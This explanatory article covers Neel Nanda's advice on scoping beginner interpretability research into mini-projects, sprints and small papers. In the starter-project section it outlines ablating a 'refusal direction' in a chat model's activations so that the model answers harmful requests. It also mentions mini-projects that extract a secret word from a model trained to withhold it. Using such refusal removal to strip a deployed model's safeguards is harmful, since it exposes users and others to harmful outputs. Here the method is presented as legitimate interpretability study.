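# Neel Nanda's advice to scope junior research to a minimum viable paper

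## What Nanda advises and why he tells beginners to start small

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. When 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed him in 2025, he was 26, had no PhD and had mentored about 50 people in four years. He advises newcomers to begin with projects that take days, move up to ones that take a week or two, and commit to a paper only when early results justify it.

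Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how AI models work by examining their internals. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little. When the model processes a prompt, it computes more numbers, called activations. Researchers can read all of these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean. In the other part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda compares the work to biology, where researchers have learned a great deal about organisms even though evolution had no reason to make them easy to understand. In one early project, he took a small model that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and worked out from its weights that it did the sums with Fourier transforms, a way of breaking a signal into waves.

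This field is convenient for beginners because the models it studies already exist. Anyone can download an open model, alter some activations partway through a computation, and see within minutes how the answer changes. Much of Nanda's advice depends on this easy access and quick feedback.

Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a non-profit programme in which new AI safety researchers work full-time for about three months under an experienced researcher. His fellows write a paper in that time, but only after a selection stage that gives them practice on smaller projects. He wrote his public advice mostly for people without mentors, who have to arrange that practice themselves.

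### The paper comes third

In September 2025, Nanda set out the sequence, which starts with at most a month on the basics. He means a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, so a person with a job can take longer. In that time the beginner codes a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) from scratch, learns a few standard techniques well enough to program them, and skims the literature. The mistake he sees most among academic types is spending months reading papers before running anything. Nobody feels finished after a month, but he tells people to move on anyway and learn the rest when a project requires it.

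Nanda next recommends two to four weeks of mini-projects, which are throwaway research projects of one to five days each. A typical one repeats a key result from a published paper and extends it slightly, for example by checking whether it holds on a newer model. In another, the beginner tries as many techniques as possible to extract a secret word from a model trained not to reveal it. Each mini-project ends with a post-mortem, a written review of what worked, what failed and what to change. Nanda wants people to spend at least an hour on it.

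Beginners don't need to publish their mini-projects. Nanda has no objection to writing up a good result, but he treats that as a bonus. He also tells beginners not to worry yet about whether an idea is new or even very good. This advice suits someone who is trying to learn how to run experiments and interpret the results, rather than to get a paper out.

Sprints begin only after that. A sprint is one to two weeks of work on a single project, after which the researcher decides whether to continue or pivot to another project or line of attack. The default is to pivot. If the researcher keeps continuing a project, it gradually becomes a long one, and these long projects produce the papers. Nanda expects the shift from mini-projects to sprints to be gradual, with projects becoming somewhat more ambitious and researchers thinking more about which problem to pick and how to write it up.

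On this schedule, a full-time beginner who uses the whole first month reaches the first sprint after six to eight weeks, with perhaps half a dozen mini-projects finished and no paper written.

The phrase "minimum viable paper" is a summary of Nanda's advice, not a quotation. His nearest wording is "minimum viable basics", which refers to the month of preparation. The label adapts a term from software start-ups, where a minimum viable product is the simplest version that real customers can try. In research it means the smallest piece of work that supports at least one claim worth publishing, with evidence that would convince a sceptic. Nanda says something close to this in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), where he holds that a single important claim can be enough for a great paper if the evidence is strong enough. The label can still mislead, because it suggests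 that a beginner sets out to write a paper and looks for the least work that will suffice. Nanda wants beginners to set out to learn research, which may or may not lead to a paper.

### Some skills take minutes to practise and some take months

The order of the sequence rests on the claim that people learn research by trying something, finding out whether it worked, and adjusting. The time between trying and finding out is the feedback loop. With a short loop, a person gets many corrections a day instead of the few a year that a long loop allows. Nanda sorts research skills by the length of their feedback loops.

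| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Grasping the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to pivot; recognising a bad idea without doing the project |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

The rows overlap. Interpreting one result is a quick skill, but Nanda includes in it the slow skill of noticing when a result that looks convincing doesn't support the claim. Likewise, a beginner can produce a write-up in days but take far longer to learn to write one that a stranger can follow.

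Most of what is in the bottom two rows is research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended decisions such as which problem to choose and which anomaly to pursue. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) uses the term for more than choosing problems, which is often all people mean by it. He includes designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and picking out of many messy findings the one that is both interesting and defensible. He thinks talent plays a part but that people mostly acquire taste, partly as intuition and partly as explicit knowledge of what the techniques can do and what others have tried. He compares this to training a neural network, which starts with poor settings and needs many varied examples before its outputs are useful.

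A beginner who starts with a six-month project chooses the problem in the first week, using the skill they have least of. They find out whether the choice was good only at the end, so they get one lesson in choosing problems in half a year. Thirteen two-week sprints fit into the same time. If every sprint ended in a pivot, the beginner would still have chosen a problem thirteen times, seen something of how each choice turned out, and practised giving up on things, which they might never do in a six-month project.

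Each of those thirteen verdicts is less useful than the verdict from a single half-year project. A researcher might drop a good idea after two weeks when it needed three, and choosing a two-week problem is easier than choosing a six-month one. But even if each verdict counts for much less, a beginner still learns more from thirteen of them than from one.

Longer projects also require more judgement calls. Suppose, for illustration, that a project succeeds only if the researcher gets five open-ended decisions right. Someone who gets each one right 90% of the time will succeed about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). At 70%, the figure is about 17%. Real projects are more forgiving, since people can notice a bad decision and reverse it. Still, a moderate gap in judgement becomes a large gap in outcomes as the number of decisions grows, and a three-day project involves fewer of them.

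Even a small project needs a problem, and beginners lack the taste to find one. Nanda suggests they cheat by extending a paper whose main result already works or by getting a problem from a mentor, and he recommends leaning on a mentor for the first project or two wherever possible. For people ready to aim at a paper, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* offers the similar shortcut of picking a project whose story will be obvious, for example that a new method beats the best existing one on a particular measure. Shortcuts like these let beginners put off taste, the slowest skill, and practise the faster ones, which also help them gather the experience that taste needs.

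### Why not plan the paper from the start

Nanda doesn't think beginners would work more efficiently with a paper in mind from the first day, because the first stage of a project, exploration, often has no hypothesis. He divides the work that comes after choosing a problem into exploration (gathering information), understanding (testing hypotheses) and distillation (writing up). Exploration can start from a question as loose as what changes inside a model when a company trains it to chat, and in his experience it often takes more than half of a project.

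Nanda argues that junior researchers tend to get stuck in the exploration stage because they believe they have already reached understanding. They think they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad that they have neither. Promising a paper at the outset creates the same pressure, since a paper needs a claim and they don't yet know what they can claim. Nanda also warns that people who aim at a conference from the beginning can drift towards questions that look good and evidence that reviewers like, at the expense of finding out what is true.

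Nanda also tells people to expect projects to fail often, including the more ambitious ones that come after the mini-projects, and he starts by assuming that any new result is false. He doesn't say how many projects fail, but his argument depends only on beginners being unable to tell beforehand which ones will. But they can limit how much time they lose, because a failed mini-project takes a week at most.

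Nanda thinks that early on, almost anything beginners do is valuable much more for what it teaches them than for what they discover. So they have little reason to regret a badly chosen project, as long as it was short and they reflect on it afterwards.

Nanda finds that people develop conviction well before they learn to doubt a bad idea, and he often mentors people who start out too attached to a flawed one. He regards it as good training to pursue a favourite idea once or twice and watch it fail, especially at the mini-project stage, when failure takes up little time. This may be the best argument for starting small, because the people most inclined to insist that their idea is worth six months are, at this point in their training, badly placed to know.

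Nanda's advice and reasoning are based only on his own observations as a mentor. He had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025, which is plenty to generalise from, but he reports no comparison between beginners who started small and those who didn't, and he describes his sorting of the skills as rough.

### Who the advice suits

Nanda wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* for people in mechanistic interpretability. He hopes the advice will apply to any empirical science with short feedback loops, and possibly to other fields, but warns that it may not suit a particular reader. During exploration, he wants people to produce a new plot every few minutes, or faster, when the experiments allow it. Short feedback loops matter because a five-day mini-project can't return a result if a single experiment means training a large model for three weeks. Even within his own field, he steers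 beginners away from projects that need a lot of computing power.

The durations date from September 2025. Nanda was already attributing a good part of the improvement he had seen between successive groups of MATS fellows to better AI coding tools, and the tools have improved a great deal since. They probably shorten the durations at the top of the table more than those at the bottom. A beginner can now do more in five days, but deciding what to do is still about as hard.

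Nanda gives the same advice to people with research experience in another field. He thinks they should expect to relearn some of their instincts, though they may get through the mini-projects faster. The preparation he describes is for independent research. That is often enough for academic labs, but most industry labs also want people who can work in a large codebase alongside hundreds of colleagues, which people won't learn to do from solo mini-projects.

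Temperament matters too, because people prone to opposite mistakes need opposite advice. Some researchers spend months stuck on one idea and need someone to tell them to stop. Others keep switching ideas or wait for a perfect project, and "be ready to pivot" is close to the worst advice they could hear. Nanda suspects that most people know which kind they are, and asks them to ignore what he wrote for the other kind. For mini-projects, he advises against getting attached to the first one, which was probably a bad choice, and against switching so quickly that you never learn how to get unstuck.

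## Choosing a first project and deciding when to expand it

A first mini-project has to produce a result within a few days. Nanda suggests extending a published paper as a shortcut, but a beginner can still pick a bad one, because some papers are much harder to extend than others.

Nanda's example of a project that needs too much computing power is training cross-layer transcoders, large auxiliary networks that imitate parts of a model in a form people find easier to read. He also warns against highly technical methods such as sparse feature circuits, which trace cause and effect through a model using many small learned components. A beginner could spend the whole week getting one of these to run and never interpret a result. Someone working alone also usually pays for their own computing, while MATS offers technical fellows in its next cohort up to $16,000 a month for it.

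### A starter project

One starter project in Nanda's guide is to replicate and extend *Refusal is mediated by a single direction*, a paper about how chat models refuse harmful requests. At any point in the computation, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper claims that a single direction in this space largely controls whether the model refuses.

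To check this, the beginner might collect a hundred requests that the model refuses and a hundred harmless ones, and record the model's activations at a middle layer for each. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the refused ones gives a candidate direction. The beginner then removes that direction from the activations while the model reads harmful requests, to see whether it stops refusing, and adds it while the model reads harmless ones, to see whether it starts. Both steps are worth repeating with a random direction. If the random one works as well, the experiment has shown only that disturbing the activations changes the model's behavior.

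The simplest extension is to repeat all this on a newer model. Nanda considers that easy because the beginner can reuse the same requests. Looking for a direction for another concept, such as flattery, is harder because the beginner has to write new prompts and decide how to measure flattery. Even with the easier extension, a beginner can corrupt the results without noticing, because open models use different conversation formats and the wrong one may make a model only slightly worse.

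This project starts with a hypothesis, but Nanda also wants people to do some projects without one, where they take a strange model or a new technique and try to work out what is going on.

### Screening your own ideas

Once people move on to sprints, they start choosing more of their own problems. Nanda suggests setting aside at least an hour to write down 20 or more ideas, however bad, and then rating them by gut feeling. For the top few, he asks:

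- What would success look like?
- How surprised would I be if I worked on this for a month and nothing interesting had happened?
- What skills does it require, and do I have them or could I easily gain them?
- What models, data and computing power does it require?
- How does it compare with the most relevant earlier work?

The month question is the most useful of these because people who like an idea will readily call it promising, but find it harder to claim that they would be shocked if it failed. Someone extending the refusal paper to a similar model should be quite surprised to get nothing, since the method has worked before, but that result shouldn't surprise someone trying to find where a model stores its long-term plans at all. That doesn't rule out the second project, but it's a poor choice for someone who needs practice finishing things.

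Asking what would count as success also shows when a project has no outcome that anyone could check. "Understand refusal better" has this problem, and narrowing it to "find out whether one direction controls refusal in this model" fixes it.

People with a mentor can get more out of the exercise by scoring each idea out of ten before they see the mentor's scores, then asking about any large differences. They get feedback on their research taste within an hour, without having to carry out any of the projects.

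### Run the test most likely to kill the project

Screening can't show whether an idea will work, so the next step is to find out with little effort. Nanda calls this "fail fast". He asks how he could find out as quickly as possible if a direction is doomed, then looks for a confident prediction that follows from the idea and the quickest, roughest experiment that could contradict it. Often this means trying the code on the smallest available model, or training on a little data to see whether anything happens. Before any experiment longer than half an hour, he wants people to consider whether they could learn faster another way.

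In an example with invented numbers, a project has to pass two tests. Test A takes 2 days, and the project has a 40% chance of passing it. Test B takes 15 days, and the project has an 80% chance of passing it. A researcher who starts with A goes on to B only 40% of the time, so the expected time is 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 8 days. Starting with B takes an expected 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 16.6 days. The chance of passing both tests is 32% in either order, and the order only changes how much time the researcher spends on projects that fail.

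The general rule is to divide each test's chance of failure by the time it takes, and to run the test with the highest result first. A scores 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 per day, and B scores 0.2 ÷ 15 = about 0.013 per day. Even if the project were certain to fail B, the researcher should run A first, because there is a 60% chance that the project will fail A and make B unnecessary.

The rule comes from comparing the two costs. Write p for the chance of surviving a test and t for its length. A should go first when

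t(A) + p(A) × t(B) < t(B) + p(B) × t(A),

which rearranges to

(1 − p(A)) ÷ t(A) > (1 − p(B)) ÷ t(B).

The same comparison applies to any two adjacent tests in a longer list, so sorting the list by this number gives the order that requires the least work. This assumes that the project must pass every test, that the results are independent, that the researcher can run the tests in any order, and that the researcher learns each result only when the test ends.

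Nanda recommends *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), a blog post on the same problem by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt says he used to do the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part and find an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan. He had made little progress for over a year. After he began doing the most informative tasks first, he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too.

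Steinhardt gives two versions of the rule. One assumes, as above, that failure shows only at the end of a task. The other assumes that it can show at any moment, so tasks are sorted by −ln(p) ÷ t. The two can give different orders in close cases. In his example, a 30-minute task succeeds 90% of the time and a four-hour task succeeds 40% of the time. The first version puts the short task first, while the second puts the long one first by a narrow margin. Steinhardt moved to the second version because he thought the first required checking every possible order of a long list, but sorting works for both. He admits that nobody can estimate these probabilities well and uses only rough categories himself, so the choice hardly matters in practice.

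He expects a larger gain from breaking up the slow tests. If a project needs a big dataset that will take weeks to prepare, the researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read some by hand and compute a few statistics. This may show in an afternoon that the dataset is unsuitable, though it won't prove that the full dataset is suitable. In the illustration, a one-day check that caught most of B's failures would have removed most of the risk of wasting 15 days.

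Quick tests do lead researchers to abandon some good ideas. A bug can make an experiment fail as convincingly as a false hypothesis can. Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an approach, so he wants to know why it failed before he gives up on the approach. This is partly because he once spent months on different methods that all had the same flaw, although he had the evidence to see this within a couple of weeks.

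### When to stop

Many projects stop teaching the researcher anything without clearly failing, so Nanda sets time limits. In a mini-project, someone who has learned nothing in two hours should switch to another approach. After two or three dead ends, they can pick another problem. In the longer sprints, he allows about five hours without learning anything new before trying a different approach, and two days before seriously considering a different project. Since people lose track of time when they're absorbed, he suggests a timer every hour or two as a reminder to check.

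These time limits restart whenever the researcher learns something, even if it's that their favourite explanation is wrong. Making ten more plots that look like the previous ten doesn't restart them.

The post-mortem at the end of each sprint is longer, taking an hour or two. Pivoting by default makes sense at that point because people who have just spent two weeks on something usually want to continue, whether or not the results justify it. Nanda thinks pressure to pivot is one of the more valuable things a mentor can provide.

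Steinhardt wants stronger evidence before giving up on an idea. He doesn't think a few failed attempts and fading enthusiasm rule one out, and says that when he feels pessimistic but can't show that an approach is doomed, he often becomes more optimistic about it. His view and Nanda's conflict less than they seem to, because Steinhardt is judging whether an idea is wrong and Nanda whether the next two weeks would be better spent on something else. A researcher can pivot without deciding that the idea was bad, as long as the post-mortem records that the question is still open.

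Nanda regards getting unstuck as mostly a matter of skill. He suggests that people who pivot too readily first try reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt, looking through the data, or setting a five-minute timer and listing every possible explanation. The time limits make more sense as limits on how long to stay stuck after trying these, rather than as a reason to pivot at the first two-hour lull.

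### Does pivoting by default pay?

Another example with invented numbers illustrates when the default helps. Suppose one idea in five is good, and a researcher has 12 weeks. If they spend all 12 on a single idea, they have a 20% chance of success. They could instead try up to three ideas in two-week sprints and continue with the first good one. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Even if the good idea comes last, six weeks remain to finish it.

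So sprinting more than doubles the chance of success, but this assumes that a sprint always reveals a good idea. If the researcher recognises a good idea only a fraction r of the time, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.2r)³. At 50% recognition it's 27%, and below about 36% recognition the single bet does better. Nanda lists knowing when to pivot among the skills that people learn slowly, so a beginner without a mentor could plausibly be near that threshold. The default can make this worse, because a researcher who demands spectacular results before continuing will drop more of the good ideas along with the bad ones.

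The 49% figure also assumes no false alarms. If a quarter of the bad ideas look good after two weeks and the researcher commits to them, it drops to 39%, even if the researcher recognizes every good idea. The figure also assumes that the ideas are independent. If three ideas all rely on the same mistaken assumption, trying all three is no better than trying one. Beginners can reduce this risk by taking their ideas from different papers or people.

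The assumption that six weeks is enough to finish a paper is the most doubtful one, and the easiest to check against a real schedule. If finishing takes eight weeks, there's only time for two sprints and the chance of success is 36%. If it takes ten, there's only time for one, and the advantage is gone. A shorter programme has the same effect. MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort ran for 10 weeks, which would leave four weeks to finish after three sprints.

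The single bet is also a bit exaggerated, because few people would spend 12 weeks on an idea that had visibly failed by week four. Someone who bets on one idea but is willing to drop it gets part of the benefit of sprinting. The fixed review adds a date on which they have to decide whether to continue.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that trying several things helps. *An Empirical Study of Resource Allocation in Research Labs* (Zhuo, 2025) analysed nearly a million experimental trials that structural biology labs ran on more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. The labs behaved much as if they followed the Upper Confidence Bound rule, which ranks each option by its results so far plus a bonus that is larger for options with fewer tries. In simulations from another version of the study, *Exploit or Explore?*, labs that didn't explore produced substantially less work and earned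 fewer citations. These were professional labs, so the finding supports exploration in general more than two-week sprints for beginners.

### How Nanda's MATS stream expands projects in stages

Nanda runs his own MATS stream in much the same way, with a larger commitment at each stage and fewer people. His call for applications in summer 2025 set out these stages:

| Stage | Length | People | Work |
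|---|---|---|---|
| Application | About 12 hours, at most 20 | Anyone who applies | Research on a problem of the applicant's choice, with a write-up |
| MATS exploration phase | 5 weeks, online | About 32 | Three part-time weeks of preparation, then a full-time two-week sprint in pairs |
| Research phase | 12 weeks, in person | About 8 | A paper, written in pairs, with a 90-minute check-in each week |
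| Extension | 3 to 12 months | Those who want to continue | Finishing the paper and sometimes writing a second |

The preparation weeks include mini-projects of several days, so participants go through the whole sequence in five weeks. Nanda then chooses people for the research phase based largely on their sprints. About 16 pairs do a sprint, and about eight people, enough for four pairs, continue. He has used some form of this process for years. According to MATS, his fellows in the winter of 2023–24 did a month of remote training that ended in a sprint and helped decide who got in.

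The stages kept the same lengths and numbers for the summer 2026 cohort, according to Ha (2025) in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*. The exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March and the research phase from 1 June to 21 August. But the extension now lasts 6 to 12 months across the programme, and roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for it get it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Most of the selection therefore happens early, when each person has spent weeks rather than months.

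A beginner doing a sprint alone can abandon a project after a week and lose very little. A pair in this stream's exploration phase has two weeks to produce something that Nanda will judge against 15 other pairs, which gives them a reason to choose a safe problem or keep going with a weak one. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, though, Conmy, an Anthropic researcher who went through MATS himself, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

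Other MATS mentors also let fellows test projects before committing, but for different lengths of time. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try them before stating their preferences. A fellow on another team in early 2026 reported spending about five of the 12 weeks running small experiments and looking for a good idea, while most teams seemed to settle on a project within two weeks.

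## What a small paper must contain

A successful sprint leaves the researcher with a pile of plots, some half-tested guesses and perhaps one result worth publishing. To turn these into a paper, they have to decide what to claim. Nanda recommends one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences of a paper. The easiest way to make a paper smaller is to drop a claim, which also removes the experiments, figures and background that went with it. Another way is to make the remaining claims more modest.

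### Narrower claims need less evidence

Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* lists five kinds of claim. The table gives an invented example of each for the refusal project described earlier, and roughly what evidence it would need.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | In at least one model, removing one direction stops refusals | One trustworthy case |
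| Narrow | In this model, removing the direction stops more refusals than rewording the request does | A fair comparison in that setting |
| Hedged | There is suggestive evidence that one direction controls refusal in this family of models | Several results pointing the same way, with the gaps stated |
| Systematic | One direction controls refusal in most open chat models | Many models, chosen without regard to the result |
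| Guarantee | One direction always controls refusal | A proof, or something close |

Nanda includes guarantees only for completeness, as he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

Suppose a researcher removes the direction, tries 20 randomly chosen harmful requests, and the model answers all 20. That is plenty for an existence proof but weak support for "this nearly always works". If the method failed on a fraction f of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 tries would be (1 − f)²⁰, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 14%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate by the same standard would take about 300 requests without a failure, and that still wouldn't show whether the method works on any other model.

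Weakening a paper's claims makes it less interesting, so it's only worth doing up to a point. Hedging also can't fix a broken experiment, because a result produced by a bug isn't even suggestive evidence.

### The evidence that stays

Nanda points out that convincing a sceptical reader is harder than convincing yourself, partly because the reader hasn't seen everything you have. Even the smallest project therefore needs some checks.

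A small paper first needs a strong baseline, the simpler or standard method that a new one must beat. People often show that their technique gets decent results, which supports only the claim that it works at all. Someone who steers a model by adding a direction to its activations should show that this works better than changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They should also put real effort into the prompt, since it's tempting to spend far more time tuning the new method.

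Researchers also have to test other explanations for their results. The original paper on RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, attributed its success to a meaningful direction in the activations. Later work found that a random direction did just as well, because adding any large enough vector broke the model. A wrong explanation can also make successful predictions. Nanda once predicted from theory which algorithm a small network would use, and felt very confident when the key evidence later fitted. Other researchers then found that the network was using a different algorithm.

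Unless the claim is an existence proof, readers also need some randomly selected examples, since anyone can find three striking ones in a large dataset. The random examples can go in an appendix. The limitations belong in the main text, because the authors know the weak points of their work better than any reader. Nanda thinks more highly of papers that admit their limitations, though he isn't sure whether doing so helps them get published.

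Nanda wants people to recheck every experiment they plan to mention, or at least 75% of them, before they start writing. Where possible, he wants them to redo the critical ones a different way. If AI tools wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends reimplementing it by hand.

Much of the rest of the paper can be cut. Nanda considers conclusions mostly useless, and he sees little value in a long related-work section as long as the introduction explains how the work differs from the closest earlier papers. Appendices don't need polish. He would rather see one experiment whose result is hard to deny than several mediocre ones, and he suggests asking what would go wrong if each part of the outline were removed.

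### Cutting down "Thought Anchors"

*Thought Anchors* (2025) examines which sentences matter most in the chain of reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did the work at MATS, with Nanda as the main supervisor.

Their main method is to delete a sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue from that point 100 times. They keep the runs in which the replacement sentence means something different, and measure how much the final answers change. In one problem, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies 5 digits by 4 to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its thirteenth sentence it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. When the model writes something different at that point,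 it usually gets the answer wrong.

The paper has roughly three claims:

- A few sentences have an outsized effect on the answer, and they tend to be ones where the model plans or reconsiders, not ones where it calculates.
- Some attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, focus on these sentences. The authors call them receiver heads.
- Blocking attention to one sentence shows which later sentences depend on it.

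The first claim could have been its own paper. That paper would need at least the resampling experiment, the filter for replacements that mean the same thing, and a comparison with the older method of interrupting the model and forcing an immediate answer. The older method misses the thirteenth sentence because, at that point, the model has only just started the calculation that will help it.

The claim also needs enough data. Bogdan and colleagues used 20 chains of reasoning, half of which reached the right answer, from 10 maths problems. That's enough to say what tends to happen when this model does hard maths, but not to describe reasoning in general. A beginner with less computing power would do better to use fewer problems and narrow the claim than to cut the 100 reruns per sentence, even though a chain of 70 sentences requires 7,000 reruns. If the model is right about half the time,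 100 reruns measure its accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points, while 10 reruns give a standard error of 16 points.

The second claim needs evidence that the heads focus on these sentences because of the sentences' role and not their position in the text, and the authors acknowledge that position confounds their analysis. It also needs evidence that the heads matter. When they disabled the 512 of the model's 1,920 heads that behaved most like receiver heads, accuracy fell from 64% to 28%. Disabling mostly other heads, matched by layer, lowered it to 37%. The difference has a p-value of .02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time.

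By Nanda's own standards that is weak. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* warns about p-values between .01 and .05 and cites 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. About 74% of the findings with p-values of .005 or below replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. Nanda credits these points to Paul Bogdan, joint first author on *Thought Anchors*. The head-disabling experiment is in an appendix, which seems right for a result that someone should repeat before relying on it.

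For the third claim, I'd expect a sceptic to require at least that the results of blocking attention agree with resampling on the same pairs of sentences, because blocking attention puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training. The paper uses attention blocking mainly for the base-16 example and doesn't repeat it on the second model, so it could have waited. The online viewer could also have waited, as could the comparison with a model not trained to reason, which showed a difference for only one of the paper's two models. Repeating the resampling on the second model was optional too, if the claim named only the first, but it adds a lot of credibility.

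Cutting all this would have weakened the paper's case, which rests partly on three different methods pointing to similar sentences. Nanda values agreement between unlike experiments more than repetition of similar ones. Still, resampling was the part the team built on. It is central to a second paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

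In a paper of any size, it is worth choosing examples impartially and explaining how, as the first paper does. To illustrate how 20 heads behaved, it uses the problem whose number came first alphabetically, with a random choice between the correct and incorrect attempts, and explains this in the caption.

### Projects with an obvious story

*Thought Anchors* introduced a new measure and had to argue that it was a good one. Beginners can avoid this by comparing two methods on an existing measure. They then know the claim, the baseline and the main experiment before they start, and have less room to reinterpret a disappointing result.

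A small paper's outcome can be too predictable. Nanda loses interest in papers that apply a method in a standard setting where he already expected it to work, because he learns little from them. In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information. A success that readers considered 95% likely carries about 0.07 bits, while one they considered 50% likely carries one bit. So a beginner should look for an obvious comparison in which informed people would disagree about the winner.

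### When and how to write

Nanda suggests that researchers check whether they have anything to write up by listing everything they have learned and showing the list to someone else. For each item, he suggests asking whether they would be comfortable defending the claim that they have real evidence for it, and why anyone would care. He also suggests looking for whatever was hard to do, since other people may not have done it. He admits that beginners find this hard to judge and advises them to ask someone experienced if they can.

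The researcher first lists the claims and the key experiments for each in a few bullet points, then writes the abstract, an outline, the introduction, and a full draft, in that order, asking for comments at every stage. A mentor can fix a bad argument in a bullet-point outline much faster than in eight pages of prose. Nanda recommends, only half jokingly, spending about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. The abstract gets so much time because many readers never get past it.

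Nanda tells people to start writing about a month before a conference deadline. That would be a third of the 12-week research phase of his MATS stream. People often discover while writing that they need another experiment, and starting early gives them time to run it.

### Where to publish

Nanda doesn't think the form of the write-up matters much if the evidence is clear and strong. Forms differ mainly in how much extra work they take.

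| Outlet | Extra work | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Least | None to post |
| arXiv, a server for papers that may not have had peer review | Little, given a good blog post | Moderation, plus an endorsement for newcomers |
| Workshop, a smaller event usually attached to a conference | Formatting and peer review | Much lower than a conference |
| Conference | Considerably more, ideally with an experienced co-author | High, but erratic |

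Nanda thinks people overestimate the bar for arXiv and workshops. If a workshop is "non-archival", authors can also submit the same work to a conference. Conference decisions are erratic. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021, another leading conference, gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers, and one set would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other picked out for special recognition.

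arXiv has become less welcoming to beginners since Nanda wrote his guide. Since 21 January 2026, a university email address no longer qualifies a first-time author to post, and they need an endorsement from an established author in their field. Someone working alone should find an endorser well before the paper is ready. Reviews and position papers have needed peer review first since a rule change in late 2025, according to Avasthi (2026), so a literature survey is no longer an easy first submission.

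On 1 October 2026, arXiv also began limiting every author to two submissions a month, counting rejected ones. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363. Few beginners will reach the limit, but the complaints behind it are relevant to small papers. 闻乐 (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that arXiv's staff object to "thin papers" with little in them and "salami papers" that slice one study into several. A paper with one claim can avoid both complaints if the claim is worth knowing and a reader can assess it without a companion paper.

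Careless use of AI now carries heavy penalties. arXiv can suspend authors for a year over unchecked AI output such as invented references (CERN Courier, 2026). After the suspension, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. ICLR (2026) rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references without giving them a full review. Nanda suggests asking a model for a first draft to overcome writer's block, but not copying that draft into the paper. Anyone who uses a model this way should check every citation by hand.

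### Why publish a small result at all

Nanda allows beginners to start with a private document shared with friends, but he pushes them towards public work because research that nobody reads adds nothing to what people know. Public work is also their best credential, because employers and mentors have to judge applicants on little information and a finished project is hard to fake. Nanda thinks good work counts whether the author did it in a prestigious PhD programme or alone.

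A first-author conference paper can help a career too, especially if it's one of the first two. Nanda advises ignoring reviewers for most of the project, packaging the work for them near the end, and undoing any changes that made it worse before posting it on arXiv.

The same applies when the idea didn't work. Nanda prefers a carefully analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one, and says he thinks well of people who publish negative results. Many reviewers are less keen on them, so a blog post or arXiv paper may be more realistic than a conference paper. A negative result is most useful when people had good reason to expect the opposite, as with a failed replication of a popular paper.

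When a method fails, readers will also wonder whether the researcher made a mistake. The best way to address this doubt is to run the same code on a case where the method is known to work. If someone can reproduce the refusal result on one of the original models but not on a newer one, they have probably learned something about the newer model. If they can't reproduce it on either, they should look for a bug before writing anything.

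## Objections to starting small and the evidence on each side

The main evidence for Nanda's approach is his record as a mentor. By August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Five of the eight fellows in that summer's cohort had started with little experience in the field. He had also helped eight to ten people he hadn't selected for the research phase turn their sprints into papers.

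The record is impressive, but it can't show how much starting small contributed, because Nanda selected these people twice, first from their applications and then from their sprints. Suppose ten people in a group of 32 would publish a good paper under any competent mentor. If the sprints helped Nanda get seven of those ten among his eight fellows, seven of the eight would publish even if nobody had learned anything from the sprints.

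The fellows also had Nanda's supervision. He describes his main role as lending people his research taste, and says he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. Someone who follows only his public guide gets the sprints without the check-ins. Many fellows also used the extension to finish their papers, so not all the papers were quick to produce.

The people Nanda turned down are more informative, because they had done only five weeks of preparation and sprinting. If their cohort was about the size of the next one, he turned down about 24 people, and a third or more of them still wrote a paper with his help. But they had already passed the first selection, and he may have helped the ones with the best sprints.

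A fair test would randomly assign some pairs to short sprints and others to a single long project. It would need about 58 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the publication rate from 50% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Nanda supervises about four pairs at a time, so the test would take about 29 cohorts. Most of the evidence for and against his advice therefore has to come from other sources.

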